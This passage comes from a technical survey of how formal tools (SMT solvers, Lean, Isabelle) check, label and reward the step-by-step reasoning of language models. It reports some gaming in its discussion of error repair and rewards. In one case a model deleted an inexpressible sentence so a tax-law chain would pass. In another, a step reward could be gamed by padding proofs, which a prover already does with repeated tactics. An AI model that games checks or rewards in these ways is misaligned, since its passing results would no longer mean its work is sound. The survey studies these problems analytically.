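Added premises can also expose an error. One BioASQ chain went from the claim that certain channels in cell membranes let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons to the conclusion that they could deliver large drug molecules. The solver found a contradiction only because the model had added the premise that all such drug molecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons. A biologist might dispute that premise, but I think it is a significant benefit that readers get a short, written list of assumptions to accept or reject.

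*Safin-1.5* (2026) gives the model a smaller role. The solver searches for a proof and identifies the missing links, and the model judges only whether each proposed link is reasonable.

Feng and colleagues also returned failing chains to the model with the error reports. Pass rates rose to 60.1%, 33.4% and 25.2%, but the share of right answers barely changed, and on ProofWriter it fell from 75.8% to 74.1%. Some repairs were cosmetic. One tax-law chain had failed because it contained the statement "there might be jurisdictional implications", and the solver's language cannot express "might". The chain passed after the model deleted the sentence.

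### Stating each mathematical step in Lean

Mathematical steps need fewer common-sense premises, but some are beyond what a solver can prove. Lean is more expressive, though as *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) points out, a Lean proof proceeds by tactics rather than sentences and requires details that prose omits. The usual solution is to turn each prose step into a small theorem, with the step's premises as hypotheses and its result as the goal. An automated prover then searches for tactics that prove it.

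Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, applied this to solutions written by language models. In one of their examples, $n$ leaves remainder 2 when divided by 7, and the step replaces $(n+2)(n+4)(n+6)$ with $(4)(6)(1)$. GPT-4o turned the step into a theorem whose hypothesis is the remainder of $n$ and whose goal is that the two products leave the same remainder when divided by 7. It put `sorry` where the proof should go. A second model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, makes up to 16 attempts to fill it, and Lean checks each one. GPT-4o can also reply that a step needs no check, for instance because it only repeats something. Liu and colleagues ran the system on Llama 3.1's solutions to 500 competition problems, with these outcomes:

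| Outcome | Steps | Share of steps | Solution reached the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated and proved | 25,017 | 57% | 56.7% |
| Stated, no proof found | 5,792 | 13% | 40.4% |
| No check needed | 10,049 | 23% | 43.7% |
| Not successfully stated | 2,794 | 6% | 48.9% |

Lean accepted statements for 30,809 of the 43,652 steps, or 71% (the paper gives 72.2%), and the prover proved 81.2% of those. Of all the steps, 51% belonged to solutions with right answers. Among steps whose proofs failed, the figure was 40%, so a failed proof is a real but weak signal. If failed proofs reliably marked false steps, far fewer of those solutions would have reached the right answer.

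Safe therefore doesn't reject a solution just because a proof failed. A tiny neural network estimates whether the solution is right from the sequence of outcomes, without any of the text, and Safe combines this estimate with a PRM's score. When choosing among five Llama 3.1 solutions on the MATH-500 test, the outcomes alone gave 55.1% accuracy, the best PRM alone 58.1%, and the combination 60.0%. Safe requires roughly four to eight times as many model queries as a PRM.

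### Three readings of a failed proof

When the prover finds no proof, the step may be false, the translation may have turned a true step into a different and possibly false statement, or the statement may be true but the prover too weak to prove it in the attempts allowed.

Safe's instructions to GPT-4o contain a bad translation. In the original problem, a function equals $ax+3$ when $x$ is above 2 and $x-5$ when $x$ is between −2 and 2. For the graph to be unbroken, the two formulas must agree at $x=2$, which gives $2a+3=-3$ and $a=-3$. The sample translation has the hypothesis $x=3$ instead of $x=2$. Under that hypothesis $a=-5/3$, so the theorem claiming $a=-3$ is false and no prover can prove it, even though the original step is correct.

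A literal translation can fail too. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." Mathematicians assume the set isn't empty, but a Lean version that omits this condition is false.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *HERMES*, try to distinguish these readings. Their prover tries to prove the statement and its negation in parallel. For a claim about all values meeting certain conditions, the negation is that a counterexample exists. If the prover proves the negation, the problem is a false step or a bad translation rather than a weak prover. To catch bad translations, a model translates the Lean statement back into English and compares it with the original step before the prover starts. If the system can't translate the step, or can't prove either the statement or its negation, it reports that verification failed.

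HERMES checks steps while the model is still solving a problem, whereas Safe reviews finished solutions. The model chooses which steps to submit. HERMES stores proved steps and supplies the most relevant ones as hypotheses for later checks. DeepSeek-V3.2 called it 5.5 times per problem on MATH and 10.4 times on AIME. The prover found proofs for 87% of translated steps on MATH and 76% on AIME, and human experts judged 86% of translations faithful on MATH and 80% on AIME. With a limit of 8,192 tokens per problem, the model's average AIME accuracy over five runs rose from 49.3% to 74.7%.

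Whether a failure comes from the translator or the prover depends heavily on how many attempts each gets. The translator caused over 60% of failures with one translation attempt per step, but 10% or less with more. The prover caused up to 95% of failures when it had one proof attempt. On HARDMath2, a set of difficult applied problems, accuracy with one translation attempt stayed between 15% and 17% whether the prover had one attempt or sixteen. More proof search doesn't help when the translated statement is wrong. Four attempts at both translation and proof raised accuracy to 30.3%.

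Whether a step can be proved or refuted also depends on its subject. Of 100 steps that HERMES could neither prove nor refute, 30 were about geometry. Mathlib has far fewer definitions and theorems for geometry than for algebra.

### Errors that the translator repairs

Translation can also turn a false step into a true statement, which the checker then accepts. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) call this silent correction in *FaithformBench*. They altered correct steps to make them wrong, translated both versions, and had a prover test the results. One altered step assumed $3^x=5$ and gave a value of 51 where the correct value was 45. Kimina, a model trained to write Lean, treated $x$ as a real number in the correct version but as a natural number in the altered one. No natural number satisfies $3^x=5$, so the hypotheses were impossible and the false result followed from them.

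All four translators trained specifically for Lean had high rates of silent correction, and those that handled correct steps best were also the most likely to repair wrong ones. General-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 did this significantly less often. Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026), who built a system that checks students' proofs in Lean, warn in *LeanSide* that silently repairing a flawed argument would keep students from seeing whether the system had understood and verified their own reasoning. For process supervision, silent correction is the worse kind of error because it hides the wrong steps that the check is meant to find.

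Sometimes a translation is wrong but the proof succeeds by luck. Liu and colleagues present a step about the six-digit number 21420N, where N is the last digit. This number equals $214200+N$, but the Lean theorem uses $21420+N$. The proof still succeeds because the theorem concerns divisibility by 3, and both 21420 and 214200 are divisible by 3.

Newer models translate better, at least when the input is a well-formed problem. The method in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) flags a translation as unfaithful if Lean accepts proofs of two different answers to a problem that has only one. It flagged 1.8% of the problems GPT-5.6 Sol translated. It misses any mistranslation that still allows only one answer, and it doesn't test how the model would treat a wrong step.

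### Letting a model fill the gaps

Kuo Zhou and Lu Zhang took a more permissive approach in *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving*. When they had a model translate whole solutions into Coq, a proof assistant, fewer than 10% of the correct solutions passed. Their system, MATH-VF, instead uses a simple logical language that allows gaps between premises and conclusion. A model judges whether each conclusion follows, using SymPy and Z3 as aids.

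This avoids many failures caused by missing detail. On ProcessBench, MATH-VF averaged an F1 score of 74.1 without training, compared with 78.3 for a large trained PRM. It scored slightly higher than the PRM on olympiad problems and ten points lower on grade-school ones.

The price is that a correct tool can support a wrong verdict. In the worked example that Zhou and Zhang print, the system receives a function $f$ in multiplied-out form and has to check whether $f<0$ implies $x^2<y$. The correct factorisation is

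$$f=(3^x+1)(x^2-y-1),$$

but the printed one has $+1$ instead of $-1$ in the last bracket. The model then asks Z3 whether $x^2-y+1<0$ and $x^2\ge y$ can both hold. Z3 correctly says no, and the model declares the conclusion true. But at $x=y=0$, $f$ is −2 and $x^2<y$ is false. HERMES could also have mistranslated this step, but given the original formula, Lean would never have accepted a proof of it.

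### When "false" means two different things

A check can fail even when the translation of each sentence is accurate and the proof search is adequate. Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, used a fixed program, not a language model, to translate 187 questions about small sets of facts and rules into Lean. For claims labelled true, the program tried to prove the claim. For claims labelled false, it tried to prove the negation. Lean accepted these proofs:

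| Version of the problem | Claims labelled true | Claims labelled false |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 28 of 29 | 12 of 32 |
| Redundant rule removed | 42 of 42 | none tested |
| Essential rule removed | 22 of 22 | 0 of 20 |
| Contradiction added | 12 of 12 | 18 of 30 |
| Total | 104 of 105 (99.0%) | 30 of 82 (36.6%) |

The benchmark uses closed-world reasoning, in which a claim is false if it doesn't follow from the facts and rules, but Lean requires a proof that the claim is false. Removing an essential rule makes a conclusion unprovable without making its negation provable, so Lean accepted none of the 20 negations. A stronger prover wouldn't accept them either, because they don't follow from the remaining facts and rules.

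The 99.0% is also less impressive than it looks, because a simple program had already derived the true claims by applying the rules repeatedly, and Lean confirmed its derivations. In the row with contradictions, the premises allow Lean to prove both a claim and its negation, so the 18 accepted negations are not evidence that those claims are false.

Bao and colleagues use Lean only to confirm true claims and leave false ones to the rule-applying program. They also describe an alternative, which is to add an axiom that turns "not derivable" into "false". Whether a claim that can't be derived should count as false depends on the text. The benefits document says that a child qualifies if they are under 21 and live with a parent. Most readers would conclude that a 25-year-old does not qualify, but the solver can't derive this because the rule says "if" and not "only if".

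## Labelling prose steps from formal proofs to train a verifier

Safe and VeriCoT have to translate every new solution before they can check it, so each check takes several model calls, and a bad translation can make the result wrong. Another approach uses the formal checker only once, to label a set of training examples. A model trained on those labels then judges steps in ordinary language without any formal tool. Translation errors can still make some of the labels wrong. Random errors may partly cancel out over thousands of examples, but the model learns to repeat consistent ones.

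### Where step labels usually come from

The most direct source of step labels is human annotators. Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems for PRM800K, the dataset they used to train their PRM. Such labels are expensive, and annotators often disagree. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 30% of the annotated solutions for ProcessBench were discarded for lack of agreement.

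*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the annotators with sampled continuations, a method Xiong and colleagues also used. It labels a step by how often a model reaches the right answer when continuing from that step. But a right answer is weak evidence that the steps before it are right, especially on hard problems. In *ProcessBench* (2024), 3.5% of the solutions with right answers to grade-school problems contained a faulty step, compared with 51.8% for the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared PRMs trained on different labels by their F1 score at finding errors on ProcessBench. PRMs trained on human labels scored 56.5, compared with 46.5 for labels from a language-model judge and 40.1 for labels from sampled continuations, although the human-labelled set was less than a third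 of the size of the other two. Continuations can't supply labels for proofs, because there is no final answer to compare.

### Labels for steps already in formal language

FoVer, the method of Kamoi and colleagues, avoids translating prose steps by labelling steps that a model wrote in formal language to begin with. In their example, the given facts are $A\to B$, $B\to C$ and $A$, and the task is to derive $C$. A model writes two steps:

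1. From $A\to B$ and $A$, conclude $B$.
2. From $B$ and $A\to B$, conclude $C$.

The solver looks for a counterexample to each step:

$$\text{Step 1: } (\neg A\lor B)\land A\land\neg B \qquad\qquad \text{Step 2: } B\land(\neg A\lor B)\land\neg C$$

The first formula is impossible to satisfy, so step 1 is correct. The second holds when $A$ and $B$ are true and $C$ is false, so step 2 is incorrect. $C$ does follow from the given facts, but the step cites $A\to B$ instead of $B\to C$.

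Z3 labelled 20,000 steps of this kind. Isabelle labelled another 20,000 from formal proofs about grade-school word problems. Isabelle normally halts at the first error, so a program ran it once per step, replacing every other step's proof with `sorry`. The labels therefore record local soundness and don't follow the first-error rule.

The labels don't depend on whether the formal statement matches the original problem either. In one example, Qwen 2.5 7B turned a problem about two people's ages into a formal statement in which Simon's age in 2010 is his current age plus $2010-2022+2005$, which adds a calendar year to an age. The step that substitutes 57 for the current age is labelled correct because it follows from that assumption. The next step, which replaces the bracket with 83, is labelled incorrect. Both labels are right for the problem as formally stated, which is the version the PRM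 is trained on.

If each step is checked alone, every step can pass in a proof that assumes $A$, derives the goal from it and never justifies the assumption. Kamoi and colleagues therefore left out logic problems whose solutions use temporary assumptions, including proofs by contradiction.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to answer "correct" or "incorrect" for each formal step, then tested them on ordinary prose. The ProcessBench scores are AUROC, the chance that the PRM scores a random correct step above a random wrong one. The other rows give the percentage of right answers when the PRM picks the best of seven solutions, averaged over the tests in each group.

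| Test | Llama, before → after | Qwen, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 67.4 → 77.3 | 75.9 → 85.8 |
| Mathematics | 53.0 → 54.7 | 64.8 → 66.2 |
| Logic in prose | 48.9 → 50.6 | 54.2 → 56.6 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 47.8 → 55.6 | 58.4 → 58.4 |
| Schedules, shuffled objects, word sorting | 74.0 → 80.0 | 69.7 → 70.7 |

Formal training clearly carried over to finding errors in prose. It helped much less with choosing answers, apart from Llama's gains in the last two rows. The "before" models had no training in scoring steps, so some of the improvement may come from practice at the task itself. A random quarter of the data worked about as well as all of it, which fits that explanation.

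The trained Llama model also applied the formal standard to prose steps, sometimes unhelpfully. When a solution rounded 5.444… to 5.44 on the way to a whole-number answer, the model lowered the step's score from 1.00 to 0.68. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) also applies formal step checks to prose reasoning, but uses them to train the model that does the reasoning.

### Writing the prose and the Lean together

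FoVer leaves the PRM to apply what it learned from formal steps to prose. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, label the prose itself:

1. Take a theorem that already has a Lean statement from a public collection.
2. Ask a Claude model to prove it in numbered steps, each a sentence of ordinary mathematics paired with the Lean line that carries it out.
3. Compile the Lean lines without showing the writer the result.
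4. Have a second model call read the steps and Lean's messages and decide whether the first failure is mathematical or merely formal. It may repair a formal slip once, and it discards proofs whose prose and Lean disagree.
5. If the proof compiles, label every step correct. Otherwise, apply the first-error rule.
6. Train the verifier on the prose and the labels alone.

The writer gets no feedback because it would use the feedback to repair its mistakes, and the verifier needs to learn from real mistakes, which the writer makes without being asked to. Withholding feedback also produces more natural text. In an earlier procedure, 55.2% of the incorrect proofs contained words such as "unjustified" or "invalid" that pointed out the error. Without feedback, only 2.3% did, and a word filter removes those.

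One training example concerns the claim that, for every exponent $k\ge2$ and every bound $N$, some $n>N$ divides the sum of the $k$-th powers of its divisors. In shortened form, the attempt and its labels are:

| Step | Label |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix an arbitrary bound $N$. | correct |
| 2. Try $n=1$. | correct |
| 3. It remains to show that $1>N$ and that 1 divides the sum. | correct |
| 4. Obtain $1>N$ by direct evaluation. | incorrect |
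| 5. For $n=1$ the sum is 1, which 1 divides. | incorrect |

The proof goes wrong at step 2, but Lean accepts that step for the same reason that it accepts `left` when only the right-hand side is true. Step 5 is true and counts as incorrect only because it comes after step 4. The full text of step 4 also includes admissions that the claim "need not hold in general" and is the "weak point" of the construction. The filter missed this wording, so a verifier could learn to look for such admissions instead of checking the mathematics.

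Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues started with about 17,800 theorems and ended with 10,634 proofs, 6,370 correct and 4,264 incorrect, containing 152,005 labelled steps.

### How many "incorrect" steps are sound

To test the labels, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 a sample of proofs without showing it the labels. They drew the sample from the larger pool that existed before the last round of filtering. Opus disputed 1 of the 52 proofs labelled correct, but it found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect.

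If a complete proof compiles and the prose matches the Lean, the label "correct" is well supported, but a line can fail to compile even when the mathematics is right. One attempt in the pool tries to prove that if $d$ divides $n$, then $2^d-1$ divides $2^n-1$. Its third step uses the fact that $x-y$ divides $x^m-y^m$. The Lean line named the corresponding library lemma in a form that this version of Mathlib doesn't accept, so the pipeline labelled that step and the two after it "incorrect".

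The second model call is supposed to catch such cases. It sorts failures into ten classes, six mathematical and four formal. In a second audit, Opus judged 30 flagged steps from each of six classes, deciding whether each was true and adequately justified:

| Class of the first failure | Judged sound | Kept in the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite in the wrong direction | 28 of 30 | no |
| Misapplied theorem | 26 of 30 | no |
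| Other | 26 of 30 | no |
| Misused automation | 23 of 30 | no |
| Unjustified assumption | 13 of 30 | yes |
| Invalid inequality bound | 13 of 30 | yes |

In the four formal classes, 77% to 93% of the steps labelled incorrect were sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues were right to remove all the proofs in those classes, which made up more than a third of the incorrect proofs. But in each of the two other classes given the same test, which they kept, 43% of the steps labelled incorrect were also sound. Those two classes account for about half of the 4,264 remaining incorrect proofs. If the rate holds, roughly 900 of the 4,264 have a sound step marked as their first error, not counting any in the four mathematical classes that the second audit skipped. With 30 steps tested per class, the true rate in either class could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 61%.

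Opus may have missed some real errors, which would make these rates too high. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues still accept that most of the 13 are sound steps with a faulty Lean line that the second model call misclassified. The repair rules probably contribute, because they let the model fix punctuation or a renamed lemma but not change a tactic or add a hint. The model therefore can't repair the proof of a true inequality when `nlinarith` fails to prove it.

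A failed Lean line can also differ in meaning from its prose sentence. One proof in the test set, LeanPRM-Bench, concerns 1985 distinct numbers whose prime factors are all below 26. There are nine such primes, so there are $2^9=512$ patterns of odd and even exponents, and two numbers with the same pattern multiply to a perfect square. Step 5 is the claim that any $n$ of these numbers contain at least $(n-512)/2$ separate pairs with matching patterns. Its label is "incorrect", on the grounds that the text doesn't justify the count.

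But the text does justify it, because as long as more than 512 numbers remain, two of them must match, so you can remove that pair and repeat. The gap is in step 6, which counts the square roots of the pairs' products as if they were all different. Two pairs can have the same root, since $1\times16$ and $2\times8$ both equal $4^2$. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both placed the first error at step 6, and the benchmark marked them wrong.

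Lean checks the formal line exactly, but the label on the prose sentence also depends on language models, which judge whether the sentence and the formal line make the same claim and whether a failed check reflects a mathematical error.

### What the verifier learned

The verifier, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, reads a theorem and a prose proof, writes out its reasoning, labels every step and gives an overall verdict. Training samples eight responses to each proof and reinforces those that score above the group's average. For a proof with an error, the reward is

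$$r=0.7\,R_cR_i+0.3\,\mathbf 1[\text{the overall verdict is right}],$$

where $R_c$ is the share of the correct steps that the verifier labels correct and $R_i$ is the share of the incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. Suppose it flags only step 5 of the proof that tries $n=1$. Then $R_c=1$, $R_i=1/2$ and $r=0.65$. Labelling every step correct earns 0, and labelling every step incorrect earns only 0.3. For a proof without errors, the product gives way to a score of 1 if every label is "correct" and 0 otherwise.

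Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained the same model in the same way on PRM800K. The rows below use different measures, so only comparisons within a row mean anything:

| Benchmark | Untrained | PRM800K labels | LeanPRM labels | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 | 80.3 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 | 81.0 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 | 81.8 |
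| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 | 47.6 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 | 84.5 |

The first row is the percentage of proofs in which the verifier labelled every step as the benchmark does. This measure rewards learning the benchmark's conventions as well as its mathematics. For example, the benchmark labels the last step of an unfinished proof incorrect. One such proof ends with "Let S denote the sum of all the a_i", which is a definition and can't be false. The prompt doesn't mention the convention, and all four commercial models in the study accepted every step of this proof. A LeanPRM verifier trained for longer marked the last step incorrect.

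Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench are better evidence, because other groups made them. Their proofs are difficult, and gains of more than nine points over the PRM800K verifier are substantial. Training a model on final answers helped it solve more problems but had little effect on its ability to verify steps. It scored 48.3 on LeanPRM-Bench, within a point of the untrained model.

On ProcessBench, the LeanPRM verifier scored 8.1 F1 points lower than the PRM800K verifier and barely higher than the untrained model. These F1 scores can't be compared with FoVer's 85.8. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suspect that the low score comes from a difference in labelling conventions. Their labels mark the first unjustified step, while ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it makes the solution invalid. Over a longer training run, the number of times the verifier flagged a step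 before the one ProcessBench marks rose from 158 to 379. Training on sound steps labelled incorrect could also cause early flags, and nobody has examined these flags to find out which explanation is right.

The practical benefit so far is small. On IMO-GradingBench, which has about 33 human-graded proofs for each of 30 problems, the LeanPRM verifier chose a correct proof from 16 candidates 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice and 33.2% for the PRM800K verifier. The verifier only accepts or rejects, so it chooses at random among the proofs it accepts. The PRM800K verifier accepted about 79% of all the proofs, although only 30% were correct.

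LeanPRM contains proofs by recent Claude models, while PRM800K contains GPT-4's solutions to problems with short answers, so the datasets differ in their text as well as their labels. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not train a verifier on their own proofs with labels from a language-model judge, and they say they can't tell how much of the gain comes from Lean. They add that Claude's mistakes may cover a narrower range than a verifier should detect.

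### Checking students' proofs

Step labels from Lean can also go directly to the person who wrote the proof. *LeanTutor* (Patel, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) translates a student's proof into Lean one step at a time, compiles after each step and stops at the first error. It then searches for a tactic that would continue the proof, and a model turns the result into a hint.

The researchers tested the translation on proofs about the arithmetic of natural numbers, with exactly one prose step per tactic. GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model, received a reference solution to each theorem. It translated 56.8% of the tactics correctly but got every tactic right in only 18.0% of the correct proofs. They made incorrect proofs by deleting a step near the end. In 30.1% of these, the model translated everything before the gap correctly and Lean then reported an error at the gap. Much of the success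 came from the reference solution, as the model found the required tactic only 32% of the time when it did not appear there.

Two graders rated the feedback on 21 incorrect proofs. The suggested next steps scored 3.7 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 2.8 for those from the same model without Lean, but the two versions tied at 3.4 on identifying the error. All 21 came from the proofs that the system had translated successfully, so the ratings don't cover failed translations, which are more common. Patel and colleagues expect the rule of one tactic per step to fail in harder proofs.

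Guo and colleagues, from the same group at Berkeley, dropped that rule in LeanSide. As in Safe, one model states each step as a theorem and a separate prover tries repeatedly to prove it. In LeanSide, Lean's errors guide these attempts. LeanPRM allows each Lean line one attempt and at most one minor repair, so it could probably reduce its false errors by using the same approach.

Human experts reviewed 137 proofs that students in a linear algebra course had written with LeanSide. Of the correct steps that LeanSide had translated faithfully, it rejected only 40, or 4%. Because there were about nine times as many correct steps as incorrect ones, these 40 mistakes still made up roughly 30% of its rejections of faithfully translated steps. It reported an error in 11 of the 56 fully correct proofs.

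The experts found that translation had changed the meaning of 18% of incorrect steps, compared with 2% of correct ones. A common cause was a forgotten transpose, which leaves a product of two matrices with incompatible sizes. Lean can't express such a product, so the translator kept revising the step until it compiled, which removed the student's mistake. LeanSide shows students its interpretation of each step, and in 11 revisions they found their own error by noticing that the interpretation differed from what they had written. If the same translation process were used to produce training labels, the student's faulty step would be labelled correct.

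## Using step verdicts as rewards in training

Step verdicts can also train the model that writes the proofs. Provers usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at a theorem, a program scores them, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. Under outcome supervision, a proof that fails at its third tactic after two sound ones scores 0, the same as one with no sound steps. If every attempt at a hard theorem fails, the scores are all equal and the model learns nothing. The credit assignment problem is deciding which parts of an attempt deserve credit or blame.

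### Scoring the tactics of a failed proof

Kim and Yun use Lean's verdicts to divide the credit among tactics. After splitting a proof $Y$ into tactics, they find the position $j$ of the first one with an error and give each tactic $T_k$ a score:

$$\varphi(Y,T_k)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if Lean accepts the whole proof}\\ -0.05 & \text{if the proof fails and } k<j\\ -0.1 & \text{if the proof fails and } k\ge j\end{cases}$$

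The last line applies the first-error rule.

The training algorithm needs a number for each token (a word or part of a word) that determines how strongly to raise or lower its probability. This number is the token's advantage. Kim and Yun start from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm that compares attempts at the same problem with one another. Let $g_i$ be 1 if attempt $i$ succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let $\bar g$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of these values over the group. There are two advantages:

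$$A_{\text{outcome}}=\frac{g_i-\bar g}{\sigma}\qquad\qquad A_{\text{tactic}}=\varphi(Y_i,T_k)-\bar g$$

Every token in an attempt receives the outcome advantage, and the first token of each tactic also receives the tactic advantage. That token normally begins the tactic's name, such as `rw` or `have`, so the extra credit goes to the choice of method. Subtracting the success rate $\bar g$ adjusts for difficulty, since a failure on an easy theorem then receives a larger penalty than a failure on a hard one.

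Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a theorem and two succeed, so $\bar g=0.25$ and $\sigma\approx0.43$. One of the failed attempts has five tactics, with the first error at tactic 3:

| Token | Outcome advantage | Tactic advantage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful proof, start of a tactic | 1.73 | 0.75 | 2.48 |
| Successful proof, elsewhere | 1.73 | none | 1.73 |
| Failed proof, start of tactic 1 or 2 | −0.58 | −0.30 | −0.88 |
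| Failed proof, start of tactic 3, 4 or 5 | −0.58 | −0.35 | −0.93 |
| Failed proof, elsewhere | −0.58 | none | −0.58 |

The sound tactics in the failed proof are still penalized, slightly less than the other tactics but more than they would be based on the outcome alone. Lean's verdict on a tactic changes the total by only 0.05.

The verdicts matter more when every attempt fails. The outcome advantages are then all zero in practice, but the tactic advantages are −0.05 for a sound tactic and −0.1 for a failed one. The model can therefore learn something from theorems it can't yet prove.

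If Lean doesn't finish checking a proof within the time limit, every tactic in it scores 0, which is higher than the −0.05 for a sound tactic in an ordinary failed proof. As Kim and Yun describe the method, it therefore penalises a failed proof slightly less if the proof is also too slow to check.

### What the tactic scores added

Kim and Yun trained two provers with 7 billion parameters each, using 10,000 theorems and four attempts per theorem. They tested the provers on MiniF2F and on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate textbook problems. These are the percentages of problems that one of them, STP-Lean, solved in at least one of 64 attempts:

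| Training | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 56.7 | 19.1 |
| Outcome reward only | 57.9 | 19.0 |
| Tactic reward only | 56.8 | 17.9 |
| Both | 59.2 | 19.0 |

Training on both rewards raised the MiniF2F score by 2.5 points. The outcome reward alone raised it by 1.2 points, and adding the tactic reward raised it by another 1.3, or about three of the 244 problems. The ProofNet score did not improve with 64 attempts, but with 32 attempts it rose from 17.2% to 18.6%. The tactic reward alone barely helped on MiniF2F and lowered the ProofNet score.

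The second prover, based on DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, gained even less on MiniF2F. With 64 attempts, it solved 57.4% of the problems when trained on the outcome reward, and 57.8% when trained on either the tactic reward or both. On ProofNet, it solved 18.5% when trained on both rewards, about one point more than with either alone. Most of these scores vary by half a point or more between repeated measurements, so the evidence for a benefit is weak.

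Kim and Yun also changed one part of the method at a time, again with STP-Lean and 64 attempts:

| Change to the full method | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2 | 19.0 |
| Same score, −0.1, for every tactic in a failed proof | 58.7 | 18.1 |
| No first-error rule | 58.2 | 18.3 |
| Tactic credit on all the tactic's tokens | 57.8 | 18.1 |
| Tactic credit on its last token | 57.5 | 17.7 |
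| Each tactic also credited with later rewards | 57.5 | 18.6 |
| Success rate not subtracted from the tactic score | 57.4 | 18.3 |

Under the first change, every tactic in a failed proof scores −0.1, so Lean's verdicts on individual tactics have no effect on training. The scores depend only on whether the whole proof succeeded, which makes the method outcome supervision with extra weight on the start of each tactic. This version still kept most of the gain on MiniF2F, and with 32 attempts it scored 57.7%, compared with 57.1% for the full method. Much of the benefit on MiniF2F may therefore come from emphasising the choice of tactic, which requires knowing where tactics begin but not whether they are sound.

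The results on ProofNet give more support for using the verdicts. Giving every tactic the same score lowered the result by about one point with both 32 and 64 attempts. Kim and Yun conclude that separate penalties are essential, but one point on ProofNet is only about two problems.

The method at least needs little computation. Lean has to check each proof for the outcome reward anyway, so scoring the tactics adds almost none. Each training run took less than a day on four graphics processors.

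The most important missing comparison is between Kim and Yun's scores and those of a learned PRM, which they say would need large annotated datasets that don't exist for Lean. A learned model could estimate whether a tactic helps, and the critic that Wu and colleagues trained for their proof search could have been a starting point.

### Valid steps that lead nowhere

One failed proof by the trained model shows what the tactic scores miss. The problem, from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, concerns functions $f$ from integers to integers that satisfy

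$$f(2a)+2f(b)=f(f(a+b))\quad\text{for all } a \text{ and } b.$$

The task is to prove that $f$ is either zero everywhere or of the form $f(z)=2z+c$. The model substituted nine pairs of small numbers for $a$ and $b$, simplified the results and called `omega`, which failed. Each substitution is sound because the equation holds for all integers. But the nine results only constrain $f$ at a few values, and `omega` is designed for linear arithmetic, not statements about an unknown function. The method gave `omega` the lower score and treated the substitutions as sound steps, even though the flaw was in the plan to use them.

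A positive reward for valid steps would make this much worse. Suppose each sound tactic earned 0.05 and a finished proof earned 1 more. A complete proof with three tactics would earn 1.15, while a failed attempt with thirty harmless substitutions would earn 1.50. A prover can add such steps without limit, because it can always substitute another number or restate a hypothesis.

Models pad their proofs even without such encouragement. Before the extra training, STP-Lean ended an attempt at another olympiad problem with nine repetitions of `<;> assumption`. The tactic before them was meant to close the goal, which would have left nothing for `assumption` to prove.

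Negative scores remove the incentive to collect points, but they still slightly favour a safe, useless tactic over an ambitious one that fails. This doesn't seem to have caused padding, since the average proof length stayed stable during training. But when the model was trained on tactic scores alone, it stopped improving early, which Kim and Yun attribute to the lack of an overall objective.

A better target would be the change in the chance of success. If $\Phi(s)$ is the probability of completing the proof from state $s$, a tactic that leads from $s_k$ to $s_{k+1}$ earns

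$$\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k).$$

A harmless substitution leaves the probability about the same, so it earns no reward. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that, under certain conditions, adding a reward of this form doesn't change which strategy is best. Kim and Yun present their scores as a rough approximation of such a reward, but don't claim that their scores are guaranteed to leave the best strategy unchanged.

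Their approximation assumes that the probability of success does not fall before the first error, which drops it to zero. The earlier example with `left`, a sound tactic that leaves the goal $1=2$, breaks this assumption. The true change in $\Phi$ would be sharply negative, but `left` scores −0.05, the same as a sound tactic that helps.

Nobody knows $\Phi$, but we can estimate the change in it by sampling continuations, a method Xiong and colleagues used for prose reasoning. Sampling takes a lot of compute, and the estimate depends on the model that generates the continuations.

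### Rewards for short proofs, automation and closed goals

Ji and colleagues tried simpler measures of quality when they trained Leanabell-Prover-V2 in 2025. They kept the reward for a successful proof and added one of three others. The first depends on the number of tactics. The second rewards powerful tactics such as `simp` and `linarith`, using a fixed table of values. The third rewards reducing the number of open goals. With 32 attempts per problem on MiniF2F, the results were:

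| Reward | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.1 |
| Success or failure only | 68.4 |
| With tactic count | 69.2 |
| With automation | 68.0 |
| With goal reduction | 67.2 |

The results differ from those with a plain success-or-failure reward by one to three problems, so none of the additions clearly helped or hurt. The result for tactic count is also hard to interpret, because the paper describes fewer tactics as a sign of better reasoning, but its printed formula adds the count to the reward, which would favour longer proofs.

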